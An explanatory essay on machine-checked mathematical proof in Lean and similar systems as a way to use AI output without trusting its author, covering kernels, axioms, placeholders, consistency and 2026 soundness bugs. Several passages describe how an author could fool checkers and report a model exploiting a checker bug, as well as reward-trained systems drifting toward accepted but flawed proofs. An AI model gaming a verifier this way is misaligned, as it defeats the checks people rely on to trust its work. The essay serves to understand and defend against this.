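# Machine-checked mathematical proof as a task that needs little trust in the AI that does it

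## What is a machine-checked proof, and why might its author need no trust?

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical proof written so explicitly that a computer program can confirm every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, uses "formal proof" for a proof that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in theory do this check by hand, but it has so many steps that computers do it in practice. Hales's examples include the four-colour theorem (four colours are enough for any map), the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of equal spheres, and Fermat's Last Theorem.

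People write such proofs with a proof assistant, a program that provides a formal language for statements and proofs and checks the proofs mechanically. The best known are Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and Lean. Work on Coq began in 1984 and Isabelle came out in 1986, according to an essay in Asterisk; Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. Mathematicians adopted these systems slowly because a formal proof takes much more labour than a paper one. Engineers use them to prove properties of software such as seL4, the core of a secure operating system, and Cedar, the language Amazon Web Services uses to write access permissions.

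A proof assistant's verdict does not depend on who wrote the proof. As the Asterisk essay points out, this lets mathematicians build on one another's work without trusting one another or even fully understanding that work. The same holds when the author is an AI system, so proofs interest people who want useful work from capable AI but have no good way to establish that the AI is honest.

### A theorem of two lines

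The tutorial *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, from the Lean project, has an early example so plain that nobody would normally bother to prove it: if two claims both hold, they also hold in the opposite order. A compact version looks like this:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun h => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement of what is to be proved. The word `swap` is only a label. The part in brackets introduces p and q as arbitrary propositions, which are claims that may be true or false. The claim itself comes after the colon, where `∧` means "and" and `→` means "implies".

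The second line is the proof. In Lean, a proof of an implication is a function that turns any proof of the hypothesis into a proof of the conclusion. Here `h` stands for a proof of "p and q". `And.right h` extracts a proof of q, `And.left h` extracts a proof of p, and `And.intro` joins the two into a proof of "q and p". A complete, explicit object of this kind is called a proof term. If the author had put the two halves in the wrong order, the term would prove "p and q" instead of the stated "q and p", and Lean would report an error. The kernel, a small program that applies a fixed set of logical rules, makes this check.

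Few people write long proof terms by hand. Most use tactics, which are commands or programs that build part of a proof. In an example from LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems*, a tactic called `omega`, a solver for linear arithmetic, constructs the proof term showing that a + b is positive if a and b are positive. Nobody has to trust `omega`, because if a bug makes it produce a bad term, the kernel rejects the term and the user gets an error message. A language model that proposes proofs needs no trust for the same reason, since the kernel checks its proofs too.

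Every proof rests on axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. Ordinary Lean mathematics uses three, which the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists as standard and benign. One makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, another allows choosing an element from any nonempty collection, and the third concerns quotients, which mathematicians use to treat different objects as the same. Authors can also declare their own axioms, and a theorem that uses one holds only if that axiom does. A cheat could declare the desired theorem as an axiom, so Lean has a command that lists the axioms behind any result. The list also shows whether a proof relies on `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

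Large proofs also draw on a library, a collection of definitions and theorems that other people have formalized. Lean's main library is Mathlib, a community project of more than two million lines. Human reviewers approve its contents. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, names Mathlib as the main reason to choose Lean over its rivals.

All this leaves a person much less to read than an ordinary proof does. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* recalls. The statement fits on one line of Lean:

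```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b → 0 < c → 2 < n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

In words, the sum of aⁿ and bⁿ is never cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c and any exponent n above 2. A person needs to read only this statement, because the kernel checks the proof. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, proposes supervising AI this way in general, with a human checking the question and a verifier checking the answer. The proof can be much longer than the statement. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) separately certified the hypothesis's statement, which was already in Mathlib, and a proof of 17 million lines.

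Miranda also holds that checking a translation into Lean takes far less work than checking a proof. This is clearly true for Fermat's Last Theorem, which needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. It is less certain for a theorem that rests on pages of specialised definitions, because the definitions are part of the statement and someone has to read them too. Suppose a file proves that if n is odd then n × n is odd, but defines "n is odd" to mean that n = 2 × k for some whole number k. The proof is valid and the kernel accepts it, but it shows that the square of an even number is even.

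### Finding a proof and checking one

A text from the Clay Mathematics Institute uses the number 13,717,421 to show that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Someone told only that the number is a product of two smaller numbers may not know whether to believe it, but someone told that it is 3607 times 3803 can check with a pocket calculator. Finding the factors by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on takes 3,606 divisions, while checking them takes one multiplication. The check is equally reliable whether the factors came from an honest source, a dishonest one or a lucky guess.

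Formal proofs have the same structure. *The P versus NP Problem* (Cook, 2022) describes a large class of problems, called NP, using a checking relation R(w, y). Here w is the problem and y is a proposed certificate, no longer than some fixed power of the length of w. A computer can decide whether y fits w in polynomial time, which means the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the length of the input. If w is a theorem and y is a formal proof of reasonable length, a computer can check the proof in polynomial time, but finding y is not guaranteed to be that fast. The proof of `swap` above is 45 characters long, and an alphabet of thirty characters allows about 3 × 10⁶⁶ strings of that length. Mathematicians and AI systems narrow the search with insight, analogy and trained guesses, none of which has to be reliable, because a wrong proof will fail the check.

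No one has proved that the gap between finding and checking proofs is unavoidable. If P equals NP, which most experts doubt, every problem whose solutions are easy to check can also be solved in polynomial time, and Cook remarks that a practical method for doing so would let a computer find a formal proof of any theorem that has one of reasonable length. This hardly affects whether we can accept proofs from an untrusted author, since that requires only that checking be easy. It does affect how useful the author's help is.

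### Low-trust tasks

A low-trust task is one where a check catches bad outputs regardless of the author's intentions. Factoring a number is a simple example, and proving a theorem is a much richer one. In the Lean community's online chat, Rute (2025) sketched how this could work in Lean. One party writes the theorem, an untrusted agent supplies a proof, and a tool confirms that the proof is of the same theorem.

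A machine-checked proof requires trust not in its author but in the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the check to mean what it claims: the kernel, the axioms, the formal statement, and the software and hardware that run the check. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. The AI and the checker are both computer programs, but the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a modern AI model is statistical, while the checker follows fixed rules exactly. People can inspect those rules, and the checker stays the same however capable the AI becomes.

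A check can be good enough for careless authors and still fail against a determined one. If authors only make honest mistakes, it is enough that those mistakes seldom produce bad outputs that the check accepts. An author who searches for weak points will look for exactly those outputs, so there must be none, or at least none that the author can find. If a checker wrongly accepts one flawed proof in a trillion, an honest mathematician who submits a thousand flawed proofs has about one chance in a billion of getting any of them through, but an author who can work out which flawed proof the checker accepts needs only one attempt. In logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so a flaw in the checker that lets an author prove one contradiction lets the author prove anything.

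The Lean Language Reference bases its advice on whether a proof attempt is honest or malicious. An attempt is honest if its goal is a valid proof, even if it contains bugs and mistakes, and malicious if the code is written to mislead the user or exploit the system. For everyday honest work, the check marks next to a theorem in the editor are enough. Malicious work requires a much stricter procedure, and the manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this class. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, likewise advises running certain tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it.

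This caution applies even if the AI does not want to deceive anyone. Rute (2025) discussed a case in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had exploited a bug, and guessed, without having seen the model's reasoning, that the faulty step might have looked legitimate in it. Whatever the reasoning was, a system trained with rewards for accepted proofs will tend towards whatever the checker accepts, including proofs that exploit the checker's flaws. If the AI is capable, the checker therefore has to withstand a search for its weak points.

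### Other kinds of work

Most of what one might ask of an AI can't be checked as reliably as a machine-checked proof. An essay on how a government should regulate its banks, for example, has to be judged by a reader, who needs hours and a good part of the author's knowledge. Readers still miss errors in persuasive arguments, as well as omissions and slanted selections of evidence, which a skilled author with an agenda can place where readers are least likely to look. Mathematics written in ordinary prose has some of the same weakness. Of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45 per cent came with some Lean code. Xena notes that three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. Three cases are too few to show much about error rates, but a kernel catches the sort of sign error that a tired reader can miss.

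The body responds to a drug candidate in the same way whoever designed it, but the drug is harder to test. Laboratory studies and clinical trials take years, are expensive and expose volunteers to risk, and they provide only statistical evidence. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 74 per cent chance of including no cases. Slow effects can also appear after the trial ends. A designer who wanted to do harm would aim for these rare or late effects, so the trial protects much less well against deliberate harm than against accidental harm.

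Testing a program resembles checking a proof in that a machine does it in seconds and at almost no cost. But testing can show only that bugs are present, never that they are absent, as Edsger Dijkstra said in a famous remark that The Peterman Post put to de Moura in an interview. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and no test suite covers more than a tiny fraction of them, so a hostile programmer can write a program that passes every test and misbehaves on a single untested input.

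A proof can cover all of a program's inputs at once. de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in the Lean language, got the code to pass the test suite, and then proved it correct for every possible input. "Correct" here means that the code satisfies a formal statement of what it should do, so the proof would not reveal an error in that statement.

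For a checked proof, then, the kernel does the checking, and the cost is computing time plus a person's careful reading of the statement. A proof from an untrusted author is useful on three conditions:

- The checker is sound: it never accepts a proof of a false statement, even from an author who is looking for a way to make it do so.
- The formal statement is faithful, meaning that it expresses the same claim as the informal one that people have in mind. Miranda considers a valid proof of a wrong statement worse than no proof at all.
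- The theorem is worth having. The kernel accepts `swap` as readily as Fermat's Last Theorem, and a sound proof of a faithful statement can still be of no use to the person who asked for help.

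## How does a small program check a proof of any length?

The kernel of a proof assistant checks a proof by breaking the proof term into parts, applying one of a fixed set of rules to each part, and combining the results. A longer proof needs more applications of the same rules, so the kernel doesn't have to be any larger to check it.

### Propositions as types

Programming languages sort data into types. The number 3 has the type ℕ of natural numbers, and a function that doubles a natural number has the type ℕ → ℕ, because it takes a natural number and returns one. A compiler uses types to reject a program that applies this function to a word. Lean and Rocq apply types to mathematics through the Curry-Howard correspondence. *Construction-Verification* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for applied mathematics, summarises the correspondence: a proposition is a type, a proof of the proposition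 is a term of that type, and verifying the proof means checking the term's type.

Implications are function types, as in the `swap` example, and so are statements about every object of some kind. A proof that every natural number n has a property B(n) is a function that takes any n and returns a proof of B(n). Logicians call its type a dependent function type because the type of the result depends on the input. Applying a general theorem to a particular case means applying a function, so if `h` proves that every natural number has the property, `h 5` proves that 5 has it.

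### One proof checked by hand

Suppose P is true and P implies Q. Then Q is true. Here is the theorem in Lean:

```
theorem apply_it (P Q : Prop) : P → (P → Q) → Q :=
  fun hP hPQ => hPQ hP
```

The term is a function of two arguments. It takes `hP`, a proof of P, and `hPQ`, a proof that P implies Q, and it applies `hPQ` to `hP`. Three rules are enough to check it:

- A variable has the type that its introduction gave it.
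- If f has type A → B and a has type A, then f a has type B.
- If b has type B on the assumption that x has type A, then `fun x => b` has type A → B.

The check goes from the inside outwards:

1. The kernel notes the assumptions: P and Q are propositions, `hP` has type P, and `hPQ` has type P → Q.
2. It comes to the application `hPQ hP`. The function `hPQ` expects an argument of type P, and `hP` has type P, so the application has type Q.
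3. It closes the inner function, which takes `hPQ` as its argument. This function has type (P → Q) → Q.
4. It closes the outer function, which takes `hP`. This one has type P → (P → Q) → Q.
5. It compares this type with the formal statement. They are the same, so it accepts the theorem.

If the proof were `hP hPQ` instead, the check would fail at step 2, because `hP` has type P, which is not known to be a function type. The kernel follows the same procedure whether P is a simple statement about even numbers or a deep conjecture in geometry.

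Lean's full theory has only a few more ingredients than this. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) sets out a core version with six kinds of expression: variables, universes, named constants, function applications, functions and function types. Thirteen rules determine which expressions have which types and which expressions count as equal.

Named constants keep long developments manageable. Once the kernel has accepted a theorem, it stores the theorem's name and statement. When a later proof uses that name, the kernel looks up the statement without rechecking the old proof. In Carneiro's timings, Lean's standard kernel rechecked all of Mathlib and the libraries it depends on in about 45 minutes on a single thread of a laptop processor.

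### A proof by calculation

Some statements need no argument beyond working out both sides. Lean accepts this proof:

```
theorem two_and_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The term `rfl`, short for reflexivity, proves that a thing equals itself, as in 4 = 4. The statement here is 2 + 2 = 4, so the kernel has to carry out the addition and check that the two sides are then the same expression.

Lean's definition of the natural numbers has two clauses: zero is a number, and every number n has a successor S(n). So 2 is S(S(0)) and 4 is S(S(S(S(0)))). Addition has two defining equations, a + 0 = a and a + S(n) = S(a + n). The kernel can therefore calculate:

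```
S(S(0)) + S(S(0))
  = S( S(S(0)) + S(0) )
  = S(S( S(S(0)) + 0 ))
  = S(S(S(S(0))))
```

The last line is 4, so `rfl` has the right type. For 2 + 2 = 5, the same calculation would leave four successors on one side and five on the other, and the kernel would reject the proof. Writing one million this way would take a million successors, so in practice the kernel uses fast built-in arithmetic. Carneiro lists 15 operations on natural numbers, such as addition and multiplication, that the kernel computes with this arithmetic, which is therefore part of the trusted base.

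Calculation is often not enough to prove a statement about an unknown number. The statement n + 0 = n is the first defining equation of addition, but 0 + n = n does not follow by calculation, because n could be zero or a successor and each case has its own defining equation. The proof needs induction, which covers every natural number with two finite pieces. The author supplies a proof for zero and a function that turns a proof for n into a proof for S(n). For zero, 0 + 0 = 0 holds by calculation. If 0 + n = n, then 0 + S(n) = S(0 + n) = S(n).

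### What the kernel has to handle

The kernel has to know about functions, and three other parts of the theory make it more than a few dozen lines long.

Universes are the types of types. In Lean, ℕ has type `Type`, `Type` has type `Type 1`, `Type 1` has type `Type 2`, and so on without end, while propositions belong to a separate universe, `Prop`. The hierarchy is needed because a single type of all types that included itself would make it possible to derive a contradiction, much as the set of all sets that are not members of themselves did in early set theory.

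Inductive types are types that an author defines by listing the ways to build their members, as with zero and successor. The kernel generates the matching principle of induction for each new type, and it has to refuse some definitions. This one is short and fatal:

```
inductive Bad where
  | mk : (Bad → False) → Bad
```

`False` is the proposition with no proof. `mk` builds a member of `Bad` from a function from `Bad` to `False`, and such a function amounts to a proof that `Bad` has no members. If x is a member of `Bad`, applying the function inside x to x itself proves `False`. This shows that `Bad` has no members, but `mk` can use that proof to build one. An author could use this contradiction to prove anything, so the kernel rejects any type that appears in its own definition in this way.

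Equality by computation is the most delicate of the three. In the hand check above, the types matched symbol for symbol. In real mathematics, the kernel often has to unfold definitions and calculate before it can confirm that two types agree. No program can decide every such case. *Don't trust, verify* (Broekhoff, 2025) constructs two Lean expressions that are equal exactly when a chosen program halts, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can decide whether programs halt.

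Lean's kernel applies a series of heuristics to check whether two expressions are equal. If none of them establishes the equality, the kernel reports failure, even though the expressions might be equal. A correctly working kernel may therefore reject a valid proof, in which case the author has to spell out more steps, but it does not accept an invalid one. Such rejections seem to be rare in ordinary use. Carneiro's checker stops after 1,000 nested calls of certain functions, and this limit is enough for all of Mathlib.

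Even a short proof can be slow to check. Cook's polynomial bound applies only to proofs that write out every step, whereas a Lean term can leave a calculation to the kernel, so a very short term can require an enormous amount of work. An untrusted author could waste a checker's time this way, although a time limit deals with that.

The kernel checks proofs but does not find them. Freer and Subramanian write a version of `swap` in three styles, one of them with tactics, and all three produce the same proof term. A search might take weeks and call a language model thousands of times, but the kernel would receive only the final term. Another large program, the elaborator, translates the text people write into explicit terms. Errors in its translation of a proof do no harm, because the kernel checks the result. But the elaborator also translates the statement being proved, and a reader does depend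 on that translation being correct.

### Proof terms or protected theorems

Lean and Rocq keep the proof term after checking it, so anyone who doubts the kernel can export the term and check it with a different program. This meets de Bruijn's criterion, which is that a proof assistant should produce proof objects a small, simple program can check independently. The criterion is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, who began the Automath system in the late 1960s.

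Isabelle and HOL Light follow a design that Robin Milner and his colleagues developed in the 1970s for a system called LCF. The kernel defines a protected data type, "theorem", and a few functions that create values of that type. One of Isabelle's functions takes the theorem "P implies Q" and the theorem P and returns the theorem Q, or raises an error if the inputs do not fit together. Other code can call these functions in any order and any number of times, but the programming language prevents it from creating a theorem any other way. A tactic in such a system is an ordinary program that eventually calls the kernel's functions.

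An LCF system doesn't need to store the steps of a proof once it has made the theorem, which saves a lot of memory. To check the theorem again, someone has to rerun the program that produced it. This is risky when the program's author is untrusted, because the program runs alongside the kernel and only the programming language protects the kernel from it. OCaml, the language of HOL Light, includes a function that bypasses its type system, and a hostile script could use it to forge a theorem. A proof term is data, so a checker can read it without running any of its author's code. Building a Lean file does run the author's tactics, however, so Lean offers this advantage only to someone who exports the term and checks it elsewhere. The two designs overlap, since Isabelle, an LCF system, can also record proof terms if a user asks for them.

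Metamath takes the idea of a small checker furthest. Its one essential operation is substitution, which replaces the variables in an earlier statement with expressions and confirms that the result matches. Even the axioms of logic come from the file under examination. The kernels differ in size by a factor of perhaps a hundred:

| System | What the kernel works on | Rough size of the kernel |
|---|---|---|
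| Metamath | Explicit substitution steps | A few hundred lines |
| HOL Light | Calls to ten basic rules | Several hundred lines |
| Isabelle | Calls to its basic rules | Several thousand lines |
| Lean | Proof terms | About 8,000 lines |
| Rocq | Proof terms | Tens of thousands of lines |

These line counts depend on which code is included. The figure for Lean comes from Freer and Subramanian, while *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a set of lecture notes, gives a couple of thousand lines.

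A smaller kernel is easier to inspect, but it leaves more work to the proofs and the people who write them. Metamath's kernel does not calculate, so the proof of 2 + 2 = 4 in its main library uses the definitions of 2, 3 and 4 and the associative law: 2 + 2 = 2 + (1 + 1) = (2 + 1) + 1 = 3 + 1 = 4. Larger calculations need very long proofs. HOL Light's logic is simpler than Lean's and does not let types depend on numbers. Its users cannot directly define "lists of length n" as a type for each n, so they have to state the length as a separate condition.

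Lean and Rocq put more into the kernel, which allows shorter proofs and more expressive types but adds code that could be wrong. Rocq's kernel lets users write recursive functions directly and checks that the recursion is legitimate. Carneiro notes that this check has caused soundness bugs. Lean's designers left it out of the kernel and used automatically generated induction principles instead.

### Axioms, placeholders and compiled code

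When an author declares an axiom, the kernel checks that the statement is well-formed, then adds the axiom to its stored constants without requiring a proof. Later proofs can use it like any theorem. Lean's three standard axioms are added this way.

Under *propositional extensionality*, two propositions that imply each other are the same proposition. For example, "n is even" and "n + 1 is odd" imply each other, so an author can replace one with the other anywhere.

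Freer and Subramanian illustrate the axiom of *quotient soundness* with the integers. A pair of natural numbers (a, b) can stand for a − b, so (2, 5) and (0, 3) both stand for −3. Two pairs (a, b) and (c, d) represent the same integer when a + d = b + c, and here 2 + 3 = 5 + 0. The axiom turns this relation into equality in the new type, and Mathlib uses it constantly.

*Choice* does not specify which element it picks from a collection, so an author can use it to prove that something exists without giving an example, as mathematicians often do. Together with the other two axioms, it also implies that every proposition is either true or false.

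Authors of long proofs often want to write the outline first and fill in the details later. The placeholder `sorry` lets them do this by using an axiom, `sorryAx`, that proves any proposition. Lean shows a warning where `sorry` appears, but not at other theorems that rely on the unfinished one. According to the Lean Language Reference, the editor still shows its check marks beside those theorems, and the gap is visible only in their lists of axioms.

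Using compiled code in a proof adds to what must be trusted. Some proofs involve heavy calculation, such as checking a million cases for exceptions. The kernel can do the calculation by unfolding definitions, but slowly. Lean can instead compile the calculation into machine code, run it, and accept the answer as an axiom. This is much faster, but the trusted base then includes the compiler and every library instruction to replace a mathematical definition with a faster program. Lean does not check that the program agrees with the definition it replaces.

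A dishonest author can exploit this to prove a contradiction. Suppose a function f returns `true` by its definition, but an instruction makes the compiler use a program that returns `false`. The kernel proves f = true by unfolding the definition, and the compiled code supplies f = false. Carneiro calls the general feature "unsound by design", and Mathlib avoids it.

A theorem's axiom list shows whether its proof relies on compiled code. Up to Lean version 4.28, a single axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`, covered all such calculations. Since version 4.29, according to the Lean Language Reference, the standard tactics that use compiled code add a separate axiom for each result, so readers can see exactly which calculations must be trusted for a given theorem. Independent checkers cannot confirm these results because they have no access to Lean's compiler.

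### Consistency is always relative

Even a flawless kernel would be worthless if its rules led to a contradiction, because then every statement would have a proof. In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved his second incompleteness theorem, which implies that no consistent theory with clearly specified axioms and a modest amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency. A proof of Lean's consistency therefore has to start from assumptions that go beyond Lean's own, and someone who doubts Lean may doubt those too.

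Carneiro supplied a relative proof in his 2019 thesis, whose abstract Broekhoff reproduces. The proof assumes ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and also that for every natural number n there are at least n inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes too large to reach by the usual ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones. According to nLab's *inaccessible cardinal*, the sets below such a size satisfy the axioms of set theory. ZFC therefore cannot prove that an inaccessible cardinal exists, because doing so would also prove that ZFC is consistent.

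The argument translates Lean into sets. Each type becomes a set, and each term becomes a member of its type's set. A true proposition becomes a set with one member, and a false one becomes the empty set. Carneiro shows that whenever Lean's rules give a term a type, the term's translation belongs to the type's translation. `False` becomes the empty set, which has no members, so no term can prove it. The inaccessible cardinals provide sets for the universes, which must be large enough that constructing new types never leads outside them. Each proof uses only finitely many universes, so it needs only finitely many of these cardinals.

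The thesis describes this assumption as relatively weak for its kind, and no weaker one of that kind would be enough. Inside Lean, one can build a model of ZFC with any given number of inaccessible cardinals, so each of these set theories is consistent if Lean is.

A consistent theory can still prove false statements, as Bresolin and Mamino (2026) point out in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*. If ZFC is consistent, then so is ZFC plus the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", even though that axiom would be false. They therefore go beyond consistency and show that Lean can prove a statement in second-order arithmetic exactly when set theory with the inaccessible cardinals can. Second-order arithmetic is a language for talking about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. Their example is the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. A mathematician who accepts the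 set theory and sees a correct Lean proof of the conjecture should also accept that it is true.

Carneiro reports an error in a technical lemma of the thesis that contains his consistency proof. As a result, one of the thesis's theorems, that an expression has essentially only one type, is now a conjecture. He maintains that soundness is unaffected because the translation can be done in other ways that don't use that theorem. The thesis also describes Lean 3, and its proof does not cover some features of Lean 4, though later work by Sebastian Ullrich covers part of the difference. Carneiro plans a machine-checked version of the proof.

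For most theorems, the extra cardinals are a side effect of Lean's design. Kevin Buzzard, who is leading a formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, said in the Lean community's chat in May 2025 that Wiles's proof did not use them. His own proof will formally be in a theory as strong as set theory with inaccessible cardinals. Removing the cardinals is apparently hard because universes occur everywhere in Lean.

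They do not help with the best-known questions that ZFC leaves open. The continuum hypothesis, for example, is the claim that no infinite size lies strictly between the sizes of the natural numbers and the real numbers. ZFC can neither prove nor refute it, and Carneiro wrote in the same chat in 2024 that Lean with its three axioms cannot either. If an AI submitted a Lean proof of a faithful statement of the hypothesis, using only those axioms, the most likely explanation would be a bug in the checker.

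## Can the checker itself be wrong?

A checker is a program, so it can have bugs. The dangerous kind is a soundness bug, which lets the checker accept a proof of a false statement. In 2026, a researcher using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found seven soundness bugs in Rocq's kernel, and Lean's developers fixed at least eight in Lean between 22 July and 14 September. Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, according to the Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?*

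### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is nearly a century old, and no one has proved or refuted it.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker (a separately written program that checks the same exported proof). On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour and released it that day in Lean 4.32.2. Leonardo de Moura published a postmortem on 1 August, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug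 #14576*.

The bug was in the part of the kernel that handles nested inductive types, whose members can contain collections of other members. An example is a tree in which each branch holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel failed to check some of the arguments in certain definitions of these types, and the fix adds the missing check. De Moura describes the bug as a mistake in the program, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Ordinary Lean source code could not trigger it because the elaborator checks the same arguments before the kernel receives them.

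Nanoda did check those arguments, but the version that accepted the file was a week old and had an unrelated bug. Jeremy Chen had already reported that bug, and the current version no longer had it. Kumar's file exploited both bugs. He believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's fix, suggested that the two discoveries came so close together because models had become strong enough to find such bugs.

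The Lean project advises people to check suspicious proofs with Comparator, a tool that confirms that an untrusted proof proves exactly the statement in a separate trusted file. According to the Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.32.2, a proof that exploited the bug could pass Comparator too, so people who followed this advice were still at risk. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have caught such a proof.

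### Other bugs in Lean

Lean's developers also fixed soundness bugs in the releases before and after that one. The table gives the main ones:

| Release | Who found the bug | What failed | Did it affect Comparator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 (22 July) | Patrick Hulin, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | A check on definitions that the kernel never unfolds | No |
| 4.32.2 (28 July) | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | The check on nested inductive types | Yes |
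| 4.34.0 (14 September) | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | The record of which expressions are equal | Probably |
| 4.34.0 | Selsam, with internal models | The test for whether an expression is a proposition | Probably |
| 4.34.0 | Selsam, with internal models | Memory management in Lean's runtime | Probably |

Hulin's bug was the least serious. An attacker could use it only from a program running in the same process as the kernel, and according to the Lean (2026) release notes for 4.32.1, such a program already has more direct ways to fake a result. Comparator avoids this danger because it exports the proof as data and checks the data without running the author's code.

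Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, fixed three more soundness bugs. According to the Lean (2026) release notes, one of them put Comparator's users at risk unless they also ran another checker, such as nanoda.

The first of Selsam's bugs came from a shortcut in how the kernel recorded expressions it had found to be equal. If it had found that a equals b and that b equals c, it concluded that a equals c without testing the pair. That inference is valid in mathematics, but the kernel's heuristic test sometimes fails to recognise equal expressions. The kernel could therefore get different results for a and c depending on what it had compared earlier, and other parts of the kernel relied on the result staying the same. The developers replaced the record with one that stores only the pairs tested.

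In the second bug, the kernel sometimes failed to determine whether an expression was a proposition. It then treated the expression as if it were not one and skipped a safeguard, when it should have rejected the expression. Nanoda had the same bug.

The third bug was in the runtime, the supporting code that manages memory for programs written in Lean. The runtime counts the references to each object in memory so that it can discard objects no longer in use. The counter is a signed 32-bit number, so it overflows after about 2.1 billion references, and Lean could then discard an object still in use. Exploiting this required at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The runtime now stops counting when the counter overflows and keeps the object permanently.

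According to the Lean (2026) release notes for 4.34.0, all three bugs matter to anyone checking proofs from an untrusted source. Comparator uses the official kernel, so the bugs probably exposed its users too.

Some flaws lie further from the kernel. Trail of Bits, a security company, found one while testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) includes a screenshot of Lean's editor displaying check marks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The error was in a low-level function that extracts part of a text string, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean also depends on GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with large numbers. Lean 4.34.0 requires GMP 6.3.0 or newer because bugs in older releases can make Lean unsound in rare cases. Both the string function and GMP are part of the trusted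 base, though few people would think to include them.

### How much do extra checkers help?

Suppose a checker accepts a flawed proof with probability p, and suppose that n checkers make their errors independently. The probability that they all accept the same flawed proof is then p multiplied by itself n times:

```
P(all n accept) = pⁿ
```

If p is one in a thousand, two checkers both fail on one in a million flawed proofs, and three all fail on one in a billion. On these figures, a few extra checkers would make mistakes very rare.

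However, the checkers' errors are not independent. The bug behind the Collatz case also affected Mario Carneiro's checker, lean4lean, because its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's. Programmers who work separately can also make the same mistakes in difficult parts of a checker, as with the bug that the official kernel shared with nanoda.

The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website that runs Lean checkers on a common set of tests, provides more evidence of this. In late November 2026, it listed 36 entries and 97 invalid proofs that a checker should reject. Nine entries accepted at least one invalid proof, and six of those nine accepted the same one. Some of the six are variants of one another, but they include four with different names and designs. Those four accepted 2, 2, 3 and 4 of the 97 proofs. If their errors had fallen at random, the chance that at least one proof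 would get past all four would have been about 1 in 19,000. That number makes the overlap look more surprising than it is, because the overlap was picked out after seeing the results, but it is still hard to explain without some common cause.

The calculation has a more basic problem when an author deliberately searches for bugs, because p is the probability that a flawed proof passes by accident. Such an author finds an exploitable bug in a given checker with some other probability q, which can be close to 1 even when p is tiny. If the searches are independent and one file can exploit all the bugs it needs, the author fools all n checkers with probability qⁿ. For three checkers, this is 12.5 per cent when q is 0.5 and 73 per cent when q is 0.9. For ten checkers, it is still 35 per cent when q is 0.9.

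In July, one file exploited a different bug in each of two checkers, Lean's official kernel and nanoda. This was harder than exploiting one bug, since the part of the file that exploited the kernel's bug also had to pass nanoda's checks. De Moura concluded that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both programs. Running current versions of the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean together would probably have caught any proof that exploited only one of the known kernel bugs. Nanoda did not have the Collatz bug and caught the exploits of the faulty equality record, and Lean's developers believe lean4lean never had the bug that nanoda shared with the official kernel. That summer, every pair of the three checkers shared at least one bug, except perhaps nanoda and lean4lean.

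### Making checkers more reliable

The number of Lean checkers has grown quickly. In February 2026, Breitner listed the Arena's entries in the online chat where Rute had discussed proof checking, and there were five. Three of them were complete: the official kernel, lean4lean and nanoda. By November the 36 entries included one in COBOL, one in x86 assembly language and one in TeX, a typesetting system. These are the results for the most relevant ones:

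| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs rejected, of 97 | Valid proofs accepted, of 150 | Time to check Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | 97 | 150 | 34 minutes |
| nanoda | Rust | 97 | 148 | 16 minutes |
| lean4lean | Lean | 97 | 143 | 40 minutes |
| con-leche | Lean | 94 | 144 | 17 minutes |
| con-ron | Rust | 94 | 144 | 10 minutes |

The last two declined the remaining tests and accepted no invalid proofs. The Arena ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they wrongly accept, because that error matters most. A perfect score shows that a checker avoids known mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence about undiscovered ones, which an untrusted author would be looking for.

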